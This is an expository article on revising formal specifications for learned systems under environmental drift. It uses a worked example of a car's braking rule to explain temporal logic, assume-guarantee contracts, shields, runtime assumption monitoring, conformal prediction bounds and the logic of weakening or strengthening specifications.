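# Revising formal specifications for learned systems when their operating environment changes

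## What a formal specification says about a learned system

A formal specification states, in a mathematical logic, what a system must do and usually what it may assume about its environment. Engineers write one so that a computer can check the system against it, as chip designers routinely do. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual setup, in which a verification tool takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check, and reports whether the property holds. If it doesn't, the tool normally provides a counterexample, a run of the system in which the property fails.

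The inputs are harder to supply when the system has a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network. The answer also holds only for the modelled environment. After deployment, drift (a lasting change in operating conditions) can make the environment model false even though the system has not changed. People then have to decide whether to revise the specification, and which part.

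### A car that brakes for obstacles

Consider an invented car that travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h). It has a camera and a neural network that detects obstacles ahead and estimates how far away they are. The car needs 0.5 s to process the image and apply the brakes, and on a dry road it then slows at 7 m/s². Its stopping distance has two parts:

- during the reaction time it covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 m;
- while braking it covers v²/2a = 225/14 = 16.1 m.

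The car stops in 23.6 m. Its engineers add a small margin and write the rule "brake whenever an obstacle is within 25 m", so the car stops 1.4 m short of a stationary obstacle.

### Traces and temporal logic

A trace is a record of what a system and its environment did, step by step or over time. A trace of the car might give, for every tenth of a second, the distance to the nearest obstacle, the speed, and whether the brakes are on. A specification divides all possible traces into those it allows and those it forbids.

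Linear temporal logic (LTL), which goes back to work by Amir Pnueli in 1977, describes traces that advance in steps. Its building blocks are propositions that are true or false at each step, such as "near" (an obstacle is within 25 m) and "brake". The usual "and", "not" and "if … then" combine them, and a few operators deal with time:

- "next p" holds if p is true one step later;
- "always p" holds if p is true now and at every later step;
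- "eventually p" holds if p is true now or at some later step;
- "p until q" holds if q becomes true at some point and p is true at every step before that.

The car's rule is then *always (near → brake)*. A second formula, *always (near → (brake until stopped))*, forbids releasing the brakes before the car stops. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a different kind of rule, that a system may not choose a given action *a* in three consecutive states. In LTL, this is *always not (a and next a and next next a)*.

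Signal temporal logic (STL) can specify values in metres and times in seconds, which LTL cannot. It applies LTL's operators to real-valued signals and gives each operator a time window. Its basic statements compare a quantity with zero. For example, "Always, from 0 to 2 seconds, altitude − 5 > 0" requires a drone to stay above 5 m for two seconds.

STL formulas also have a robustness value, which measures how far a trace is from the limit. It is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden and colleagues, 2023) gives an example for the altitude rule. The drone is at 6, 3 and 5.5 m at seconds 0, 1 and 2. Subtracting the 5 m limit gives 1, −2 and 0.5. "Always" takes the smallest of these, so the robustness value is −2, meaning that the drone was 2 m below the limit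 at its lowest point. "Eventually" takes the largest, so the formula "at some point in these two seconds the drone is above 5 m" would get +1. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "not" reverses the sign.

The same calculation works for the car. Suppose it starts to react when the obstacle is exactly 25 m away. The gap is 17.5 m when the brakes engage, 6.0 m a second later, 1.5 m a second after that, and 1.4 m when the car stops. The robustness value of "always, distance > 0" is therefore 1.4 m, the margin the engineers built in. A yes-or-no result would be the same for this stop as for one that ends a centimetre from the obstacle.

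The number measures distance from a limit that somebody chose, though, so it changes when the limit changes. If the drone's operators lower the altitude limit from 5 m to 2.5 m, the same flight path that got −2 now gets +0.5.

### Assumptions, guarantees and realisability

No car can avoid every collision in every conceivable world. Specifications therefore usually take an assume–guarantee form: *if* the environment behaves in such and such a way, *then* the system ensures this or that. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) describes an explicit specification of the environment as common practice in traditional formal methods, especially for concurrent, distributed and reactive systems. For the car, the guarantee is the braking rule, and "no collision" follows from it only under assumptions like these:

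- the tyres and the road allow a deceleration of at least 7 m/s²;
- the car is going no faster than 15 m/s when it meets an obstacle;
- obstacles stand still and first come into view at 25 m or more;
- the detector picks up every obstacle within 25 m and gets its distance right;
- no more than 0.5 s passes before the brakes work.

Some of these have slack. After the reaction time the car has 17.5 m left, so it can still stop in time with a deceleration of 225/35, or about 6.4 m/s², if nothing else changes. Alternatively, at the full 7 m/s², the reaction time could grow to just under 0.6 s. Each change uses the same 1.4 m of spare distance, so the car cannot stop in time if both happen in full.

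The assumption "at least 7 m/s²" is thus stronger than the car needs. "At least 6.5 m/s²" would be enough, and it is weaker because it admits more roads. Seshia and colleagues recommend looking for the weakest assumptions that guarantee the property. They add that the system must be able to check the assumptions efficiently while it runs, and that any human operator should be able to understand them. Meeting these demands may mean using a stronger assumption than the guarantee requires.

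An assume–guarantee formula is a conditional, so it is true whenever one of its assumptions is false. If the car is on a surface where it can only slow at 5 m/s², it will hit the obstacle, yet the trace satisfies the formula because the assumption about deceleration did not hold. A checker that evaluates only the whole formula will record no violation, so someone has to monitor the assumptions separately.

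A specification is realisable if some controller can keep the guarantees whatever the environment does within the assumptions. This is a much stronger condition than the existence of one trace that satisfies the guarantees. Suppose the guarantee is "no collision" and the engineers remove the assumption about where obstacles first appear. Collision-free traces still exist, but a crate may now appear on the road 10 m ahead, too close for any controller to stop in time. The specification has become unrealisable, and retraining the network will not help because the fault is in the specification.

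With the assumption restored, the controller "brake at 25 m" works. Tools for *reactive synthesis* construct such controllers automatically from LTL formulas. As *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, the environment sets one group of variables (the inputs), the system sets the other (the outputs), and the tool looks for a system that satisfies the formula. Engineers can make any unrealisable specification realisable by adding strong enough assumptions about the environment. However, the synthesis tool has no information about whether the real environment will satisfy those assumptions, which is an empirical question.

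### The world, the machine and the requirement

Nobody buys a car because it brakes at 25 m. They want it not to hit things. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, two researchers in software engineering, spent much of the 1990s working out how those two statements relate. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates three descriptions:

- the requirement R is a condition in the world that people want the machine to bring about;
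- the environment assertion E describes how the world behaves whatever the machine does;
- the specification S is a condition at the interface between machine and world, which the machine must satisfy.

Together, E and S must entail the requirement R, so anyone who knows E and S should be able to deduce R without knowing anything else about the world.

Jackson's example is a lift. When the car is rising, a sensor switches on 8.25 inches below each floor, and when the motor switches off, the car coasts up another 8 inches. Both are facts about the equipment, so they belong to E. The machine's part, S, is to switch the motor off when the sensor comes on. The lift therefore stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough for the passengers. If wear lets the car coast 9 inches, it will stop three quarters of an inch too high, even though the software has done exactly what S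 requires.

In the braking example, R is "the car does not hit the obstacle", S is "when the detector's reading is 25 m or less, command full braking", and E contains the facts about tyres, reaction time, obstacles and the detector. The detector counts as environment even though it is part of the car, because whoever writes the braking rule has to take the trained network as given. Jackson similarly treats the boundary as relative, so that for the developers of an operating system kernel, the programs that run on it are environment.

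Jackson uses "specification" more narrowly than verification researchers usually do. They write the relevant parts of E into the formula as assumptions and call the whole formula the specification. Neither usage includes the requirement. Zave sums up the lesson of her 1997 paper with Jackson, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", by saying that for requirements the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

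False environment assertions have done damage. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde recalls an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw airport on a rainy day. The serious incident that followed may have come from an unstated assumption behind the braking logic that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving along the runway. An aquaplaning aircraft moves without its wheels turning. Van Lamsweerde's running example is a car that releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the accelerator. On a hot day, the air conditioning starts and the engine speeds up, so the handbrake releases even though the driver doesn't intend to move.

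van Lamsweerde also separates facts that hold by natural law from hypotheses that merely happen to hold, such as "handbrakes are never used below −50°". The formula for stopping distance, v²/2a, is of the first kind. The value 7 m/s² is a hypothesis about roads and tyres. Assumptions, van Lamsweerde notes, tend to be more volatile as the world evolves, and when one becomes invalid the specifications that depend on it must change. Sometimes the machine itself brings the change about. Jackson mentions traffic patterns and human habits, which shift once a new system is in operation and in ways that are hard to predict.

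### Why a learned component resists specification

The most important item in E is "the detector picks up every obstacle within 25 m". To verify it, someone would have to define "obstacle" in terms of the pixel values the network receives. Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning & Software Engineering*, list what a formula for "this image contains a pedestrian" would have to cover, including distance, orientation, partial concealment, and variation in human shape and pose. They accept that a complete specification of such a network is infeasible.

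Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) similarly argue in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that if engineers could describe every stop sign at the level of pixels, they could program a detector from that description and would not need machine learning. People use training for tasks they cannot define, and they rely on labelled examples instead of a definition. A finite set of examples does not specify the correct output for images outside it.

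Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry avoid this problem by specifying the behaviour of the whole system rather than the component. For example, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues use STL to specify that whenever a vehicle with an emergency braking system is moving, its distance to objects in the environment exceeds a fixed minimum. This requirement is easy to state and doesn't refer to pixels or networks.

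A system-level formula is a natural starting point and stays close to the requirement, but some of the difficulty remains. Checking the formula requires a model of everything around the network, including the streets. If the model lets other road users do anything, it will produce many false alarms, since some behaviour of theirs always ends in a crash. Engineers also have to verify large systems part by part, which requires some statement about the network itself. Seshia and colleagues can derive constraints on the network's inputs from the system-level formula, but they regard these as a guide to where to look for counterexamples, not as a specification of the network.

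### Partial properties

Engineers can also specify some of what a correct network must do without specifying all of it. For example, a steering network must never command more than a certain angle. A network that approves loans should not refuse one applicant and accept another who is identical except for a lower income. The most studied property of this sort is local robustness, which requires every image within a small distance ε of a given image to get the same label as that image.

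Devanbu and colleagues point out that a network required to be locally robust around every possible input would have to give every input the same label. Any two images are connected by a chain of tiny changes, and if no tiny change may alter the label, it stays the same along the entire chain. Verifiers therefore check local robustness around a small sample of images, and even there the property concerns only consistency. A network that mistakes a certain pedestrian for a shadow passes if it makes the same mistake under every small perturbation.

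Xie and colleagues try to get closer to the intended meaning by adding a second network, which recognises stop signs, to the specification. The property becomes "if the second network detects a stop sign, the driving network must decelerate". Existing verification tools can be extended to check such properties, and the researchers' prototype did so on networks for German traffic signs and handwritten digits. The proof relates the two networks' outputs, so if both networks fail to detect a snow-covered sign, the property holds and the car drives on. Xie and colleagues advise training the second network on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, which makes shared mistakes less likely but cannot rule them out.

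Another partial specification describes the inputs. Many theoretical guarantees in machine learning assume that the data a model receives in use has the same distribution as its training data. Seshia, Desai and colleagues count this assumption as an important class of specification and suggest writing it in a probabilistic programming language. Like the 7 m/s² in the braking rule, it is a premise of the proofs that rely on it, so those proofs no longer apply if the streets stop resembling the training images.

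### Shields

A different approach is to check the learned component's outputs while the system runs. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes a shield as a mechanism that monitors a controller's proposed actions and overrides them when necessary to keep the system within a formal specification. The shield needs no access to the controller's inner workings. Ideally, it intervenes if and only if the system would otherwise be certain to violate the specification, now or later.

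Suppose a learned policy controls the pedals of the example car. When the nearest obstacle is 60 m away, the shield allows the policy to accelerate. At 25 m, it replaces whatever the policy proposes with full braking. A shield that enforced only "no collision" could wait to brake until 23.6 m. The shield for the written rule brakes 1.4 m earlier because it enforces the formula its designers gave it, including the margin.

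Shields are popular in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error and can do damage while it learns. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review shielding as a method that ensures provable safety. A shield must also be realisable, meaning that it can find a safe action in every state of the environment. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, insist on confirming this beforehand. Their shields kept a robot navigation task safe without lowering the policy's success rate. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that people often find the decisions of an automatically constructed shield as hard to interpret as those of the policy it supervises.

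The proof behind a shield assumes a model of the environment, so any error in the model carries over to the proof. If the example car's shield takes its distances from the learned detector, it will not account for a pedestrian the detector misses and will allow "accelerate". A separate radar would help with that, but not with the assumed deceleration of 7 m/s², which the engineers used to calculate the 25 m threshold and which the shield cannot check. On a slippery road, the shield will still wait until the distance falls to 25 m before it brakes.

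## How to tell that the environment has changed

On a slippery road, the example car's shield brakes too late, and people may not notice until a car nearly hits something. Suppose a company runs a fleet of these cars and logs every stop that ends less than 2 m from an obstacle. In summer the brakes slow the cars at 7.6 m/s², so they stop 2.7 m from obstacles and the log stays almost empty. In November the log fills up. At least five causes could explain the change, and only some of them justify revising the specification.

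### Five causes of one alarm

| Cause | What happened to the fleet | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs shifted, but every assumption still holds | Cold tyres reduce braking to 7.1 m/s², so the cars stop 1.7 m short. The specification assumes at least 7. | Keep the specification. Recalibrate any statistical monitors. |
| An assumption became false | Wet leaves reduce braking to 6.5 m/s², so the cars stop 0.2 m short. | Slow the cars down, then revise the assumption and recalculate the 25 m threshold. |
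| The learned component degraded | After an update, the detector overestimates distances by 1 m. The cars brake late and stop 1.7 m short. | Keep the specification. Undo the update or retrain the detector. |
| People's needs or the law changed | The cars still stop 2.7 m short, but the city now requires 3 m and the company has raised the log's limit to match. | Change the requirement and derive new guarantees from it. |
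| The specification was wrong from the start | One steep street has always cost the cars 1 m/s² of braking. More of them now use it. | Correct the specification and recheck every approval that relied on it. |

Cold tyres and the faulty detector leave the same gap of 1.7 m, so the company needs evidence beyond the log to tell them apart. Motion sensors show how hard each car braked. Engineers can run the current detector on summer images with known distances, and if it now gets them wrong, the detector has changed. Traces from before November show whether an assumption was already false. A change in the law doesn't show up in the cars' behaviour, so someone has to keep track of the law.

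Some cases fit more than one row. Suppose the low winter sun dazzles the camera, and the detector now picks up obstacles only within 15 m. It still does well on the summer images, so the network itself has not changed. But the assumption "the detector picks up every obstacle within 25 m" has become false. Engineers may be able to make it true again by training the detector on winter images, an option they don't have when a wet road makes an assumption false. Until then, the cars can stop within 15 m if they drive at 11 m/s.

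A new law can also leave the requirement unchanged and make an assumption false. If the city allows electric scooters on the road, people still want the car not to hit anything, but the assumption that obstacles stand still is no longer true. The Warsaw landing is a third difficult case, because "the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving" was true of most landings but false of that one. This was an original mistake, since airports had wet runways long before the aircraft existed, and the aircraft's designers had reason to look for similar mistakes.

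Engineers can sort out such cases only if somebody wrote the assumptions down. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control, verification and runtime assurance of physical systems. Only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, and few papers stated any assumption about a neural network. Li and colleagues call the result an attribution gap, meaning that when a guarantee fails, it is unclear whether the network was responsible.

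*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) presents a method that first checks whether the rest of the system satisfies its specification when perception is perfect. It then computes the weakest assumption about the perception network's outputs under which the specification still holds. Proving that the network satisfies this assumption is infeasible, so a monitor checks the outputs during operation. If the specification fails while the outputs satisfy the assumption, the model of everything outside the network is wrong.

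### Monitoring assumptions while the system runs

Nobody can confirm a component's assumptions until it has a definite environment. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) therefore verify the guarantees before deployment, on the condition that the assumptions hold, and monitor the assumptions afterwards. The monitor also needs verification, because environment data usually reaches the program through an input library that may change the data's format, and an error in that conversion could cause false alarms.

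*Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) gives a minimal example. The system assumes that a quantity in its environment is at most 0.2, and at design time the real upper bound is 0.15. During operation the bound rises to 0.25, and the monitor reports that the assumption is invalid. A rise to 0.19 would also have been a change, but it would not have made the assumption false. The example treats the invalid assumption as a violation of the safety property. This is too strong in general, because a false assumption invalidates the proof of safety but the system may still be safe.

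A monitor is most useful if it warns early. Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, asks for assumptions that fail well before the guarantee does. In one example, an autonomous car drives at 20 m/s past a lane of slower cars, any of which might pull out. It needs 40 m to stop, and only the two nearest cars, A and B, are within that distance. Seshia calculates that the car can avoid a collision if A moves sideways at less than 1 m/s and B at less than 0.5 m/s. B's limit is lower because B is further ahead and has more time to drift across before the car reaches it.

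The car rechecks both speeds every few milliseconds. If one is too high, it can switch to a degraded mode with a weaker guarantee before the other vehicle is in its path. (Seshia allows 2 s for the stop, but steady braking from 20 m/s over 40 m takes 4 s, so the limits are only illustrative.)

Road grip is harder to monitor than sideways speed because ordinary driving can only refute the assumption that the road allows braking at 7 m/s². If the example car brakes gently at 3 m/s² without slipping, the road allows at least 3 m/s² but may not allow 7. If the wheels slip at 3 m/s², the assumption is false. An emergency stop would reveal a false assumption too late. If the road allows only 5 m/s², the car needs 30 m to stop and should have started braking 5 m earlier.

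Seshia also distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty about the environment. Engineers may be unsure of the values of known parameters, such as the deceleration a road allows, but they can often estimate these from data. Not knowing how the environment's variables change over time is harder to deal with, and not knowing all the variables is harder still. For instance, a monitor for the braking rule has no variable for water on the camera lens, so it cannot report water as the cause of a problem.

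When a system cannot directly observe whether an assumption holds, it can estimate the probability that it does. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) built a monitor for each assumption to make this estimate and combined the monitors' outputs, in the simplest version by multiplying them. They tested this on a simulated underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline. In a third of the runs, one of its fins could get stuck. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of safe above unsafe cases, the individual monitors scored 0.80 and 0.66, and their product scored 0.82. On a second task, where a weak car has to climb a hill, the individual monitors scored 0.70 and 0.67, and their product scored 0.78.

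### What a finite trace can refute

A monitor's recorded trace is always finite, which limits the assumptions it can refute. For example, a single obstacle that first appears at 10 m refutes the assumption "obstacles always first come into view at 25 m or more", whatever happens later. The trace cannot prove this assumption, however many obstacles first appear at 25 m or more, because the next one may be closer.

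By contrast, a finite trace can confirm an "eventually" assumption but cannot refute it. Suppose the car is waiting behind a delivery van, and the specification assumes that the van eventually moves. If the van moves, that confirms the assumption. If it has stood there for an hour, it could still move in the next minute. For a combination such as "whenever a van blocks the road, it eventually moves", a finite trace can neither confirm the assumption for all future vans nor refute it.

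The usual remedy is to add a time limit. "The van moves within ten minutes" is false if the van is still there after ten minutes. But this is a stronger assumption than the original, and someone has to choose the limit.

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) uses only STL formulas in which every time window has an end, so a long enough finite trace always shows whether the formula holds. For "at every moment in the next 60 s, the speed falls below 5 m/s within 10 s", a 70 s trace is enough. Seshia similarly restricts the no-collision property to a short time window and to objects that the sensors can detect.

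Time limits don't help with assumptions about frequencies. If the detector is supposed to miss at most one obstacle in a thousand, three misses in a row are very unlikely but still possible. The assumption that deployment data has the same distribution as the calibration data is also about frequencies. Li and colleagues count it as falsifiable by statistical tests, but those tests can be wrong.

### Predicting the robustness value

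Statistical monitors can also warn of violations before they happen. Zhao and colleagues' method predicts the robustness value that a trace will have once it is complete. It then applies conformal prediction, which uses past prediction errors to bound how far the true value could fall below the prediction.

Suppose the example car has just started to brake. A neural network predicts the rest of the trace, and on this predicted trace the formula "always, distance > 0" has a robustness value of 1.4 m. The company also has *K* earlier traces, the calibration traces, for which it knows how the stop ended. For each of them it calculates a score:

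*R* = predicted robustness value − true robustness value

A positive score means the prediction was too optimistic. The company chooses a failure probability δ, sorts the scores from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position (*K* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. If this score is *C*, the true robustness value is at least the predicted value minus *C*, with probability at least 1 − δ.

With 99 calibration traces and δ = 0.2, the position is 100 × 0.8 = 80. If the 80th score is 0.6 m, the company can say with 80% probability that the car will stop at least 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8 m short of the obstacle.

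This works because the new trace comes from the same distribution as the calibration traces. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest 80. The bound holds even if the network predicts badly, but it is then less useful because large scores produce a large *C*. The 80% is an average over all traces, though, and the bound may fail more often on a particular street.

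### Widening the bound for drift

The argument fails under drift because the new trace no longer comes from the calibration distribution. Zhao and colleagues instead assume that it comes from a distribution at most ε away from the calibration distribution. They allow several measures of distance, and their experiments use total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. If ε is 0.05, no event's probability can change by more than 5 percentage points.

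Suppose a share β of scores falls below some value under the calibration distribution. After the shift, the share is still at least

*g*(β) = max(0, β − ε).

To be sure of 80% after a loss of up to 5 percentage points, the company has to start from 85%. With the correction for a finite number of traces, the position in the sorted list becomes (*K* + 1)(1 − δ + ε), rounded up. For the car, this means using the 85th score instead of the 80th. If that score is 0.9 m, the bound on the stopping gap falls from 0.8 m to 0.5 m.

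If ε is as large as δ, the formula gives a rank of 100, but there are only 99 scores. No finite bound exists in that case, however many calibration traces the company collects.

### What the experiments found

The 2023 paper starts with a simulated F-16 that must not fly below 60 feet. The researchers took one simulated flight and added random noise, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for the calibration traces and 3.5 feet for the test traces. They estimated the distance between the two distributions as 0.142. In each of 50 repetitions, they used 2,000 calibration traces and 100 test traces, and measured coverage, the share of test traces for which the bound held. Only the adjusted bound reached the 80% target, because it used the 1,885th smallest score instead of the 1,601st.

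Zhao and colleagues also developed two versions that bound each part of the formula separately, so that an operator can see which part is at risk. These versions are more cautious and reached 80% even without the adjustment. Both exceeded the target in a second experiment, in which a simulated robot arm had to pick up a box and show it to a human inspector. The researchers moved the box's starting area by 1 cm along two axes, and the estimated distances were 0.051 for the direct method and 0.076 for the cautious versions.

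Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, extended the method to swarms of drones and to formulas about communication between them. In the simulation, the drones' reference speed dropped from 6 to 5.9 between calibration and deployment. For a formula about one drone, with ε = 0.172, coverage with the adjusted bound was centred above the 80% target. For a formula about a swarm of five, with ε = 0.140, coverage with the unadjusted bound fell below the target.

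They then compared three kinds of neural network as predictors, with a target of 70% and ε = 0.217. Adjusted coverage was 78% with an LSTM, 69% with a convolutional network and 87% with a transformer. Each figure comes from a single run with 100 test traces, so chance alone can move it by four or five points, and the 69% is not a clear failure. The transformer made the worst predictions but had the highest coverage, because its larger errors led to a larger *C*. The cautious versions covered 100% of the traces with all three predictors. Their bounds were therefore looser than the 70% target required, and a monitor that used them would raise more needless alarms.

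### Who chooses the distance?

The adjusted bound is valid only if the real shift is no larger than ε, a value somebody has to choose. In these experiments, the researchers estimated ε from traces of the system after the shift, using 800 traces for the robot arm. A company with no such traces would have to guess ε, while one with 800 could calibrate on them directly and would not need the adjustment.

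Zhao and colleagues call ε a tuning parameter in the 2023 paper, and in the 2025 paper they write that it is often not exactly known. They compare choosing ε to robust control, where engineers also decide in advance how much uncertainty a controller should tolerate. That is a good argument against the unadjusted method, which amounts to choosing ε = 0, but it does not help anyone find the right value for a new city or a hard winter.

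ε also has to be smaller than δ, so a 99% guarantee is possible only if the distance is less than 0.01. Half a foot of extra noise in the F-16 example produced a distance of 0.142, and a reduction of less than 2% in the drones' speed produced 0.172. With total variation distance, neither system could have had even a 90% guarantee.

Engineers can also calculate the largest drift ε at which the bound stays positive. If 93 of the car's 99 scores are below the predicted 1.4 m, this is ε = 0.13. They can record this value before deployment and compare it with later estimates of the drift. If they choose ε only after alarms have started, they can silence some alarms by choosing a smaller value.

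In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a limited set of deployment traces to estimate how much more or less common each kind of trace has become, and weight the calibration scores accordingly. For example, if wet roads made up 10% of the calibration traces and 30% of the deployment traces, each wet-road score gets a weight of three. This method doesn't use a maximum distance and makes better use of a small deployment dataset, but the result depends on the estimated weights. Reweighting also cannot help with conditions that never occurred during calibration.

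### Harmless change or lost safety

In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a safety override takes control whenever the lower bound on robustness is negative. This is a reasonable precaution, but a negative bound means only that the monitor cannot rule out a violation. A larger ε can make the bound negative even if the car will stop exactly as it did in summer.

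False assumptions are also an imperfect sign of danger. When an assumption failed in Ruchkin and colleagues' experiments, the system still stayed safe in 18% of the hill-climbing cases and 6% of the underwater vehicle cases. They had looked for assumptions whose failure would coincide with a loss of safety, so other assumptions may be less informative. Detections of unusual inputs are even less closely related to safety. Ruchkin and colleagues point out that it is unclear how far an unusual image of a stop sign invalidates a proof that a car will not collide.

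A lack of accidents is weak evidence that the environment has not changed. If the fleet makes 100 emergency stops in its first winter without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 3% per stop, at the 95% confidence level.

When wet leaves reduce braking to 6.5 m/s², the monitor can correctly report that conditions have changed and that the assumption of 7 m/s² is false, which is a good reason to propose a revision. But this report doesn't establish whether the cars are still safe. The stopping-distance calculation shows that a car can stop in time if it brakes at more than about 6.4 m/s². At 6.5 m/s² it stops 0.2 m in front of a pedestrian, so safety also depends on whether people accept that margin. At 6.3 m/s² the car would hit the pedestrian, and the monitor would report the same false assumption.

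## Which part of a specification may change

When an assumption turns out to be false, engineers can change the assumption, the guarantees that depend on it, or the requirement behind both. They can work out by logic alone whether a change makes the specification more or less demanding. Engineers can easily get this backwards, because weakening an assumption makes the specification more demanding, unlike weakening a guarantee.

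### Weaker and stronger

One formula is weaker than another, and the other is stronger, if it allows every trace the other allows and more. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) defines the terms this way for LTL, and the same definition works for STL.

For the example car, the assumption "the road allows at least 4 m/s²" is weaker than "at least 7 m/s²", because more roads satisfy it. The guarantee "brake whenever an obstacle is within 36 m" is stronger than "brake whenever an obstacle is within 25 m", because a car that obeys the 36 m rule also obeys the 25 m rule, but not the other way round. Many pairs of formulas are incomparable. For example, "brake whenever an obstacle is within 25 m" and "never drive faster than 13 m/s" each allow traces that the other forbids.

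An assume–guarantee formula allows every trace on which the guarantee holds or an assumption fails. For example, "if the road allows at least 7 m/s², the car brakes within 25 m" forbids late braking only on roads with good grip. If the engineers weaken the assumption to 4 m/s², the formula also forbids late braking on a road that allows 5 m/s². The formula now allows fewer traces, so weakening the assumption has made it stronger.

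Definitions of refinement for assume–guarantee contracts include this reversal. In *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), one contract refines another if its assumptions allow at least as much and its guarantees allow no more. Any system that implements the first contract then also satisfies the second. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) explains that a refined specification is harder to meet, so a specification that accepts more environments refines one that accepts fewer.

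| Change | Example | Effect on the whole formula |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken an assumption | "at least 7 m/s²" becomes "at least 4 m/s²" | Harder to satisfy |
| Strengthen or add an assumption | add "the road is dry" | Easier to satisfy |
| Weaken a guarantee | "brake within 25 m" becomes "within 20 m" | Easier to satisfy |
| Strengthen a guarantee | "brake within 25 m" becomes "within 36 m" | Harder to satisfy |

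Adding an assumption thus lowers the demand on the system just as weakening a guarantee does, but the wording of the guarantee stays the same. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) gives an example from hardware design. A system must eventually grant every request, but it must not grant one immediately after a "cancel" signal or another grant. No system can guarantee both, because the environment can keep sending "cancel" forever.

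The assumption "cancel never occurs" makes the specification realisable, but a system built on it would ignore the cancel signal. Assuming that the environment keeps pausing the signal is enough, and excludes far fewer behaviours. Chatterjee and colleagues look for assumptions that are as weak as possible and that the environment can satisfy by itself. The second condition rules out the assumption "false", under which every system would satisfy the specification. They also show that there is sometimes no single weakest assumption.

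*Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables* (Babikian, Di Sandro and colleagues, 2026) compares the two ways of relaxing a requirement for a simulated automatic transmission. The engine must stay at or below 4,650 revolutions per minute, but in one trace it reaches 4,765. One repair raises the limit to 4,800. The other keeps the limit but suspends it once the throttle has stayed above 96.3% for 2.56 seconds, which covers the whole time the engine is over the limit. The trace passes under either repair. The tool cannot determine whether relaxing the requirement is appropriate, since Babikian and colleagues assume that experts have already decided to change the requirement and not the system.

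### The car on a wet road

Suppose heavy rain reduces the example car's braking to 4 m/s². At 15 m/s it now needs 7.5 + 225/8 = 35.6 m to stop. If it still starts to react at 25 m, it will hit the obstacle at 9.2 m/s (33 km/h).

The assumption "at least 7 m/s²" is false and has to become "at least 4 m/s²". The requirement stays the same, because people still don't want the car to hit anything. To satisfy it under the weaker assumption, the car needs a stronger guarantee, "brake whenever an obstacle is within 36 m". This leaves a margin of 0.4 m. Keeping the original margin of 1.4 m would require a threshold of 37 m.

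The new rule works only if obstacles come into view at 36 m or more and the detector picks them up at that distance. Both assumptions previously said 25 m, so the revision makes them stronger, and the engineers need new evidence for them. If tests show that the detector sees only 30 m in the rain, the car has to drive more slowly. Its speed *v* must satisfy

0.5*v* + *v*²/8 ≤ 30,

which gives a maximum of about 13.6 m/s (49 km/h), with nothing to spare. The braking rule's authors had taken "no faster than 15 m/s" as an assumption. The lower speed limit becomes a guarantee, which the part of the car that controls its speed must keep.

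The rain has weakened one assumption and made the guarantees stricter, but it gives no reason to weaken the requirement. Drift alone therefore does not justify weakening a requirement. Even on ice that limits braking to 0.5 m/s², the car can stop within 30 m if it drives at 5.2 m/s.

However, it may be late at that speed. If the specification also guarantees a timetable, there may be no controller that keeps both guarantees, in which case one of them must be weakened. A proof that the revised specification is unrealisable justifies the weakening, but people still have to choose between arriving on time and avoiding collisions.

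### The adaptation problem

Georgescu and colleagues state the general problem for GR(1), a restricted form of LTL for which tools can construct controllers efficiently. They start from a realisable specification with assumptions *A* and guarantees *G*, and a finite trace τ that violates *A*. An adaptation is a new pair, *A*′ and *G*′, that meets four conditions:

1. τ satisfies *A*′.
2. *A*′ is weaker than *A*.
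3. *G*′ is equivalent to *G* or weaker.
4. The new specification is realisable.

A trivial solution always exists. If engineers replace every assumption and every guarantee with "true", the new specification admits the unexpected trace and any controller satisfies it. It also promises nothing. The four conditions therefore define which repairs are possible, and Georgescu and colleagues add rules for choosing between them:

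- If two repairs have equivalent assumptions, the one with stronger guarantees is better.
- If they have equivalent guarantees, the one with stronger assumptions is better.
- If one repair is stronger in both respects, it is better.
- If their guarantees are incomparable, neither is better.

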